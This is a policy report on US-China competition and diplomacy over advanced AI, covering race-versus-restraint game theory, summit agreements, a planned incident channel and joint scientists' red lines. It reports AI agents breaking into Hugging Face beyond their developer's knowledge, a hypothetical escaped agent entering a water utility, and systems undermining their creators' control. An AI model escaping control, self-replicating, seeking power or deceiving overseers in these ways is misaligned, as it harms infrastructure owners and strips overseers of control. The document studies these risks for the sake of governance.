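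The country that is behind may also need more persuading. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a state which wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. If the winner takes everything and chance matters only modestly, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable between equally matched states once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If one state has a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice, the threshold falls to about 0.4 for that state, which would probably win anyway, and rises to 2.8 for its rival, which gains more from a sprint. The 15% is the paper's own estimate from surveys of experts, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

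### When each racer adds to the danger

So far we have assumed that a second country joining the race does not change the risk. That would be right if the first uncontrolled superintelligence determined the outcome for everyone. It is less plausible for accidents like those of 2026, because two careless countries would probably have more of them than one.

Suppose instead that each country that races adds its own independent risk p. If both race, they avoid catastrophe with probability (1 − p)², and each has an expected payoff of 21(1 − p)² − 20. A country that restrains itself while its rival races has an expected payoff of −20p, which is better than racing too once p exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. As before, racing alone stops being worthwhile when p reaches 8%.

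| Value of p | One risk if anyone races | A separate risk from each racer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.8% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4.8% to 8% | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| Above 8% | Stag hunt | Restraint is always better |

In a game of chicken, each country wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. Both want to avoid racing together, which makes the game what Stein calls a dilemma of common aversions, but they disagree about who should give way. A country could gain by convincing its rival that nothing will stop it from racing. It could therefore publicly dismiss the danger as a bargaining tactic, and the other government would have trouble telling whether the indifference was real.

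Above 8%, neither country needs to trust the other, because restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. The type of agreement they need depends on how the danger works as well as how large it is. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs monitoring and penalties, because each side would gain by breaking it. In the stag hunt, each side mainly needs to be sure the other is keeping to it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

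### When one side is more worried than the other

The two governments may not agree on the size of the risk. Suppose one puts it at 10% and the other at 2%, and each knows the other's view. If a second racer adds nothing to the danger, the less worried state expects a payoff of 4.5 from racing alone, compared with 3 from mutual restraint, so it races whatever its rival does. The more worried state would prefer mutual restraint, but it knows its rival will race, so it races too.

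The less worried state also loses from mutual racing by its own estimate, since it expects a payoff of 0.58 if both states race and 3 if both show restraint. This gives it a reason to sign an agreement but also a reason to break it, while its rival has a reason to keep any agreement it trusts. A treaty would therefore need penalties to keep the less worried state in compliance, but its rival would need only reassurance.

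If each state that races adds its own risk, the worried state holds back whatever its rival does, and the rival races alone. The expected payoffs are −2 for the worried state and 4.5 for its rival. A government that has studied the danger carefully may therefore give the advantage to one that has not. Shulman and Armstrong anticipated this problem, writing that the powers with the most optimistic estimates, or the most cavalier attitudes, would be more likely to take the lead.

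Exchanging evidence can help if it raises the lower estimate above 8%. Both states would then see at least a stag hunt, and restraint would be stable if each knew that the other had changed its mind. But exchanging evidence could also lower the higher estimate. If the two governments pooled what they knew and settled on 6%, halfway between their estimates, both would be back in a prisoner's dilemma in the version with one shared risk, and the worried state would lose its reason to keep to a pause.

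It also matters who supplies the evidence. The worried state gains if its rival slows down, so it wants the rival to think the risk is high whether or not that is true. The rival knows this and will discount its warnings. A test that Chinese engineers could run on their own models would probably persuade Beijing more than an American report about American models. A company's account of its own accident may also be more believable than a general warning, because admitting the accident is embarrassing.

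### If the race has already started

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared catastrophe will not restrain countries that are already racing. In Tan's model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both players equally whoever causes it. The harm is therefore the same whether or not a player deploys first, so it cancels out of that decision. A bigger catastrophe only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

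The expected loss also cancels out in the worked example. When its rival is racing, a country faces the same expected loss of 20p whether it races or restrains, so the loss gives it no reason to stop. At a 10% risk, both countries race and expect −1.1, which is worse than nothing. Tan contrasts this with the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which the players choose before the race begins. The dispute is therefore about whether the United States and China can still treat each other's racing as a choice. If each takes the other's racing as given, they have already reached the worse outcome of the stag hunt.

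The cancellation also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer brings its own risk, a country that slows down makes itself safer even if its rival carries on, and the argument weakens. Tan proposes making developers liable for harm or having the winner share the gains, either of which could close the suicide region. But nobody could easily enforce such payments between two great powers.

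*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion, arguing that domination by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment is a future one. In its model, a country's security depends on its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any country that pauses alone loses by this measure, so both race. But the measure has no term for a catastrophe that hurts both countries, so the result follows largely from leaving out the shared danger. The model may still describe leaders who expect to leave office before any catastrophe happens.

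Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race in which two firms can respond to each other by speeding up, slowing down or pausing at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster, which grows with the gap. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint from a level start is not. At intermediate levels, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing, in which the leader stops and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. If the risk is high, pacing remains an equilibrium and racing does not. Fudenberg and Koh think these results might also apply to the United States and China. Their model gives some reason to doubt that a race, once started, must continue, though it represents profit-seeking firms and assumes a particular form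 of risk.

They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached a different result, that knowing a rival's capability increases the danger, because the teams in their older model choose once and have no agreement to protect. Seeing a rival close behind only tempts those teams to take risks. Where rivals have agreed to hold back and can respond to cheating, the same information lets them catch it.

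### Limits of the model

The payoffs in the worked example are invented, and the thresholds depend on them. The 8% threshold is the extra gain from racing alone (2) divided by the difference between the payoffs for successfully racing alone and for catastrophe (25). If the catastrophe were worth −200, the threshold would fall to about 1%. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 5, it would rise to about 23%. No government knows these figures for itself or its rival.

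The two countries may not value superintelligence equally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that, so far, only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and warns that AI itself may win the race if the superpowers do not work together against the danger of escape. If Beijing values superintelligence less, it would favour restraint at a lower level of risk than the table suggests, though this may make no difference if it thinks Washington will race regardless.

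The example also treats each country as one player with one set of aims, although companies decide when to train and when to pause. A president cannot promise restraint on behalf of a laboratory whose work he cannot see. Roussel and colleagues add that elections complicate matters, since a governing party may prefer a short-term gain that harms the country later. A company or a party may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while the country as a whole is in a stag hunt.

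Finally, the model includes no inspections, so each country has to guess whether the other is holding back, and a wrong guess would leave it much worse off. Shulman and Armstrong thought that checking would require extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers, because AI research needs no rare materials that would reveal it. They also thought punishment might come too late, since a country that cheated successfully could become strong enough to withstand it. Inspections could be imperfect, but how reliable they must be depends on the risk. At a 10% risk, with the payoffs used here, a country that was only 60% sure of its rival's restraint after an inspection would still do better by racing.

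## What the two governments have discussed and agreed

Washington and Beijing have no treaty on AI, and what they have agreed is harder to pin down than the yes-or-no agreements in the models above. Each government publishes its own account of a meeting, and officials sometimes mention promises in television interviews that appear in neither account. A pledge that both governments have published is harder to disown than one official's recollection, so it helps to separate what people said from what either government wrote down. It also helps to note which danger they had in mind.

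### From Woodside to Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi discussed the dangers of AI in November 2023 in Woodside, a town south of San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a direct line between the two capitals for AI emergencies. The Biden administration counted the promise of an AI dialogue among the meeting's main achievements. The agreement to set up an emergency line came almost three years later.

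US and Chinese officials met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, with about nine people on each side, according to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024). Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, led a long American presentation on evaluating and monitoring AI and making it more transparent. The Americans wanted to learn how Beijing planned to regulate AI and how it gauged high-impact risks. They also complained that China was misusing AI, including in ways that could encroach on human rights. The Chinese delegation raised export controls and US policy on outbound investment. Washington announced new tariffs on a range of Chinese goods the same day.

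Accounts of the mood in Geneva differ. Two Biden administration officials told Bloomberg soon afterwards that the conversation had been cordial, and Bloomberg reported that both sides had stressed a wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. Two years later, four people who had attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side had dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and had quickly turned to export controls. Both accounts could be true. The meeting may have been polite but unproductive, and officials hoping for a second round had a reason to speak well of the first. Together, the accounts suggest that both sides feared a computer could start a nuclear war, but that the Chinese side did not share the American worry about AI that nobody could stop.

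The choice of negotiators may explain part of the mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the US side, with senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and the agencies that usually handle the technical side of AI governance took supporting roles. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Bloomberg that China appeared to treat the dialogue as part of managing its relations with the United States, while the Americans treated it as part of managing global AI risks.

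The two governments published separate summaries rather than a joint statement. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans also recorded a complaint about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese recorded one about restrictions on their AI industry. They disagreed about global rules as well. Beijing wanted the United Nations to have the central role, while Washington spoke instead of building a "global consensus".

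Six months later, Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. According to a White House announcement quoted by Geopolitechs, both governments agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under "human control". This put in writing the fear they had shared in Geneva. Sullivan, then national security adviser, called it "a breaking of the seal", meaning that the two governments had shown they could act together on AI.

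The published wording of the promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Software could still sort satellite images for the people who decide, or recommend a target. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and would rather add detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The sentence agreed in Lima also includes no way to check compliance. Devising one would be hard, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a computer's recommendation or simply approved it.

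The talks then stopped. Sullivan says he advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found them far more laissez-faire about AI and not particularly interested. For the next year and a half, the two governments mostly argued over chips and computing power. AI Safety in China calls the two years after the Geneva talks a freeze because officials held no other formal discussion of AI risks in that time.

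### Mythos, the Beijing summit and a slow summer

The freeze ended in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that people in industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm about Mythos in both capitals led officials to discuss reviving the idea of an emergency channel. On the Sunday before Trump's visit to China, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a line for AI like those it had with China on other sensitive subjects, but had not decided how formal it should be. The alarm was mainly about the damage Mythos could do to banks, hospitals and government databases. Mythos could cause such damage whether or not it obeyed its owner.

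Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. He confirmed to Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails for AI, but said it was "a little hard" to put them on "when we are competing with each other." Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He ranked this among the three most important achievements of the visit, alongside trade and investment, and expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks.

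Much less of this appeared in writing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) opened with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but by 19 May the White House had not formally announced an AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs. China announced one that day, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. He spoke of developing and governing AI so that it served human civilisation, but named no danger. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a wider agenda than Bessent's by proposing that the two countries "check brakes before setting off". Beijing had still not given the talks a specific subject or publicly accepted the one Bessent had given.

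No talks had taken place by 10 July, eight weeks after the visit ended and the day before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning talks, and Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to lead the September summit's agenda. In April, the White House had accused Chinese actors of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale by training their own models to imitate them, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. Washington was thus bringing its own complaint to talks about shared risks, as Beijing had done in Geneva with export controls.

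On 7 September, an AFP reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether the talks would take place in mid-September and what China hoped to get from them. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to ifeng's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026).

The AI talks were part of a trade negotiation. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on Sunday 20 September. Xinhua's short report on the tariffs and other trade business ended with a single sentence about AI. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called the discussion the countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, He and Bessent chaired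 the AI talks themselves, their teams discussed AI's potential risks and public benefits, and they agreed to set up a channel for major incidents and to meet again before the end of the year.

Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, while a vice-premier and a treasury secretary led this dialogue. They can take a proposal straight to their presidents, which a department head at a foreign ministry usually can't. But they also negotiate tariffs, so a dispute over soybeans or chips could delay talks on loss-of-control risk. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

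### The Washington summit

Xi arrived in Washington three days after the New York talks. At the White House on 24 September, he said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep its development under human control. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Xi also wanted the countries to cooperate against the misuse and abuse of AI and draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. The remark about guarding was presumably aimed at export controls.

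In Geneva, the Americans raised the risk of runaway AI and the Chinese considered it academic. Those positions had since reversed, with Xi asking for human control and the American president resisting new limits. The reversal may be smaller than it looks, because "human control" can refer to several different dangers, and Xi also mentioned misuse, in which people do harm with AI that works as intended.

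The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September announcing a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as quoted in CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. China's text followed the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh and describes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a next exchange in November 2026 and a channel for AI incidents.

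The two texts agree in substance but use different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that, by the White House's account, the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference has no practical effect, because both texts set up the same dialogue. But the Chinese text doesn't mention the agreement on the name, which is a reason to look for a second account of any agreement that only one side reports.

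Neither text names a specific danger. The phrase "risks and benefits" could cover an AI agent escaping human control, terrorists using chatbots, lost jobs and new medicines. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes this as speeding up work on military crisis communications. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but if an AI accident looked like an attack, officers might well need the memorandum before the channel.

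It was still unclear who in China was responsible for the dialogue. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning when the new mechanism would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the Chinese department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. It was also unclear whether the dialogue had already met. The reporter assumed it had not, but the Commerce Ministry considered a first dialogue to have taken place in New York, and the phrase "next exchange" in China's summit text is consistent with the ministry's view.

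### What an incident channel would need

Some have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Setting up the line is easier than getting a warning to the officials who would use it. Suppose a Chinese company is testing an agent, and the agent escapes and enters the control system of an American water utility. Before anyone in Beijing can warn Washington, the company has to notice, tell its own government and persuade an official that the event is serious enough for a call.

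Paul Triolo, the consultant cited earlier on likely triggers, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such reports, a government may not know about an incident it should warn the other about. The Hugging Face break-in shows that requiring only developers to report would not be enough. OpenAI did not understand what its agents had done until the break-in was over, so even a rule requiring developers to report within an hour of noticing would have produced a warning too late. Victims would have to report too, and someone in government would have to connect, for example, strange network traffic at a utility with an agent missing from a laboratory, perhaps in another country.

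The two governments would then need a threshold for reporting incidents. A channel that carried every reported loss-of-control incident would handle more than 4,000 a year at the rate the Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted in early August, and officials would soon stop reading the reports closely. If the threshold were serious physical or economic harm, as Kyle Chan of Brookings expects, there would be few calls, but some would come too late. For example, an agent inside a hospital network might harm nobody until a machine fails, and by then the government of that country may already suspect an attack. Triolo's trigger, unauthorised access to systems in either country, would give earlier warning but also more false alarms. The governments could use both, with technical staff sending a routine notice when an agent gets into an important system and senior officials calling each other when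 it does serious damage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants both presidents to be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

The threshold also has to settle which kinds of event count as an "incident". Before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times reported that Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, had asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government has some reason to report an accident, because silence may look like guilt, but it has no reason to report its own attack and might even present it as an accident. A government that calls to report an accident therefore has to offer evidence the other side can check.

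That is why both ends would need engineers as well as diplomats. Triolo thinks some technical staff would have to be dedicated to the task, and could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. In the water utility case, the Chinese staff would have to explain how to recognise and block the agent's traffic, and the American staff would have to compare this description with what they saw on the utility's network. If the description matched and the blocking instructions worked, the US government would have better evidence of good faith than any minister's assurance. If the description did not match, the call might make matters worse.

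Every useful detail in such a message also reveals something sensitive. To show that the intrusion was accidental, Beijing might have to name the model, describe the test and disclose the weakness the agent had used to get in, which would show Washington how capable the model was. If Washington confirmed the report, Beijing would learn how well American defenders could watch that network, and both would know of a weakness that other utilities might not yet have repaired. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of high tension, but that its survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A short standard form could limit what each side reveals. It might give the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the agent was still active and how to stop it, but omit how the company had trained the model. The governments would also have to promise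 not to use a warning for spying or as grounds for sanctions, which would be difficult because the agencies that draft chip restrictions also take part in the talks.

Of these parts, only the agreement to have a channel is firmly on record. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. After the Washington summit, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what notice each side would give. Wu was still asking in November who would be at each end. Some of what the channel would need already exists. Chinese policy already calls for developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and both countries have specialists who test models. But detecting an incident is different from having to report it to a government that may then tell a rival, and Triolo described that reporting duty as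 one both countries had yet to create for the channel.

### Shenzhen, the November round and Miami

Bessent widened the American agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. In May he had talked about keeping models from non-state actors. According to The Straits Times, he now also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Developers might discover through such testing that a model helps people make weapons, or that it evades control. The speech therefore returned to some of what Kelly had presented in Geneva two and a half years earlier. Bessent also warned that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

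Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. They had about an hour to discuss AI, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

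The main news about AI came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that no major military operation should begin without a person involved.

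Bessent's three versions of the agreement would prohibit different things. The version covering "any military decisions" would rule out a warship gun that shoots down incoming drones on its own because no sailor could react in time. A rule about launching major operations would allow that gun, but it would also allow a swarm of attack drones to choose their own targets once a general had approved the campaign. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* led with the middle version, that AI should never take major military actions autonomously, but that version doesn't define "major".

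"Involved" is also weaker than the Lima statement's "human control". An officer who has ten seconds to accept a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the understanding, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless somebody clearly defines which decisions must stay with people.

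According to VOA, none of this appeared in any written statement after the talks. Xi's published remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's description, but it is too general to confirm it because it does not mention the military. Trump's comments were even less specific. On 20 November, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, and Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders wanted regulations. The Shenzhen understanding would cover many more weapons than the Lima statement, but it is much easier to deny. Bessent said it would not affect the race for AI supremacy.

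Both governments had promised a formal round of talks for November, separate from the presidents' hour-long conversation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the most realistic goal for that round was for each country to explain how it saw the risks of advanced AI and what it could do within its own system to reduce them. UDN reported in November that the two sides had formally confirmed the round for the 27th, and that officials were preparing it within the trade mechanism, settling the agenda and participants online and in person. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri published on 24 November, included a photo caption that still gave the month of the talks as November. Abiri suggested that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to Bessent's item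 on testing. Neither the meeting on the 27th nor any agreement from it has been confirmed.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in December, at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. In the Chinese text of September, the leaders say they intend to attend each other's summits, but the text sets no AI agenda for Miami. Chan thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The trade truce is due to end in January, so tariffs may well take up most of the meeting. Even without a treaty, the presidents could usefully publish the military understanding there in words that both governments accept and say who will answer the incident channel.

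### The record, meeting by meeting

"Written down" here means that at least one government published it.

| Meeting | What officials said | What was written down | Danger the US side named | Danger the Chinese side named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Xi seemed serious about an emergency line | Washington listed an AI dialogue among the results | AI risks in general | AI emergencies in general |
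| Geneva, May 2024 | Americans presented testing and monitoring; Chinese objected to export controls | Two separate summaries | Runaway AI, misuse, nuclear war started by a computer | Nuclear war started by a computer |
| Lima, November 2024 | Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Machines deciding on nuclear use | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent expected talks within eight weeks; Trump doubted guardrails | China announced an AI dialogue | Powerful models reaching non-state actors | None in the announcement |
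| New York, 20 September 2026 | He and Bessent's teams discussed risks, benefits and a channel | China confirmed that AI talks had taken place | None made public | None made public |
| Washington, 24–25 September 2026 | Xi urged human control; Trump resisted limits | A dialogue, a further exchange by or in November, an incident channel | "Risks", unspecified | Misuse and abuse; AI outside human control |
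| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Bessent reported an agreement on human involvement in military decisions | Xi's call for human control, with nothing on military decisions | AI taking major military action by itself | AI safety risks; AI outside human control |

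## What scientists and scholars from both countries have said together

After the September 2026 summit, the two governments wrote only of "risks and benefits". Over the previous three years, scientists from China, the United States and several other countries had issued joint statements that named loss of human control over AI as a danger and asked governments for specific measures against it. The statements are not binding, and how much they reveal about what either government wants depends partly on who signed them.

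### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The table names some of the signatories at each meeting, from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

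| Meeting | Signatories from China | Signatories from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang | Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI), Li Hang (ByteDance) | Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Toby Ord |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Tang Jie (Zhipu AI) | Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Mary Robinson |
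| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Wei Kai (CAICT) | Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Sam Bowman (Anthropic) |
| London, 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Bengio, Russell |

Several of the Chinese signatories are close to the state. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and CAICT is a research academy under the industry ministry. The two most famous non-Chinese signatories, Bengio and Hinton, are affiliated with Canadian universities, so the statements are less purely Chinese–American than they may look.

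The signatories at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, thought that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might "escape human control altogether". Their statement, the first joint text, is printed in full in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They also warned that "even aligned AI systems could destabilize or disempower existing institutions", but none of their recommendations dealt specifically with that danger.

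They wanted governments to monitor large data centres, require independent audits, and register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. If a system crossed an agreed red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The English version calls AI safety "a global public good", while the Chinese version calls it a common interest (*gongtong liyi*) of the world. These are different claims. A public good benefits everyone once somebody provides it, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others, and governments need some arrangement to share it. A common interest need not have this problem. By the Venice meeting a year later, the Chinese text also used the economic term for a public good.

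### The Beijing red lines

The second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced five limits that no AI system should cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that misuse and loss of control could each lead to catastrophe, and the limits cover both.

The red lines on replication, power and deception mainly concern uncontrolled systems. No AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". No AI should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". No AI should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other red lines.

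The limit on weapons concerns misuse. It forbids AI that would substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, so even a perfectly obedient chatbot could violate it by answering a terrorist's questions.

The limit on cyberattacks covers attacks that people order as well as those AI systems start on their own. Under it, no system should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have crossed this line if they had done enough damage, and so would an agent that an intelligence service had built to carry out such attacks. The rule makes no exception for a government's own cyber weapons, though a government might want to accept it only for runaway agents.

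Most of the limits are easier to test than the one on power because they forbid an ability rather than an action. For example, engineers can put a model on an isolated network and see whether it can copy itself. If it can, it has crossed the line, even if it would never try this in normal use. To apply the limit on power, somebody would have to decide how much influence is undue, which the statement doesn't define.

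The scientists wanted governments to enforce the limits through trade. Each country would adopt similar rules at home, and any country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the limits. This would have been a heavy burden for Zhipu AI, whose chief executive signed the statement.

On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from FAR.AI, whose chief executive was a signatory.

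### From Venice to London

In Venice in September 2024, the group shifted its focus from what AI should never do to how rivals could check on each other. It asked states to cooperate on safety research and treat it as "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over AI capabilities. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that national safety authorities agree in advance on registering models, reporting incidents and making contingency plans. Before releasing a model above a certain capability level, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument meant to convince other scientists that the design is safe.

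The Venice group also wanted governments and philanthropists to fund research on verification. The group hoped that independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips could eventually let one state check another's claims about safety and large training runs without exposing private information. The proposal doesn't show that these methods would work.

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was about deception. Its signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave case studies. Participants at Ditchley Park had described escape from human control as something future systems might do. The Shanghai group asked governments to require safety tests before and after release, and proposed an international body to coordinate standards for verifiable red lines. They also wanted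 more research on systems that are safe by design. Afterwards, as in Beijing, they took their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

The London declaration of 2026 put misuse ahead of loss of control. As Tsinghua University summarised it in June, its signatories expected people with minimal technical skill to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and biological misuse to follow soon after. They called on states to recognise the spread of these capabilities as a common threat. They then said that events in cybersecurity should serve as a warning of broader challenges, including loss of control.

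The order probably reflects how close the scientists thought each danger was. It also matches the US Treasury's main concern that May. It's hard to tell whether either influenced the other, since the alarm over Mythos that spring gave both a reason to worry about hacking.

### Brookings, Tsinghua and the nuclear statement

The Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is older than IDAIS and began by discussing weapons. The two institutions first met in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS. They met in neutral countries, deliberately out of public view, and continued through the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting of IDAIS, and the Minderoo Foundation helped fund the dialogue.

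The participants wanted to learn how each country decides to use AI in its national security systems, and whether they could agree on limits. The American side listed the points both sides had agreed on in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, particularly the rules that forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. Such weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". Humans, not AI, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.

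The agreement on oversight left the details open. The word "appropriate" is as vague here as in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and "oversight or control" lets a country choose the weaker of the two. The agreement on nuclear weapons was firmer, and Biden and Xi announced a similar principle in Lima that November.

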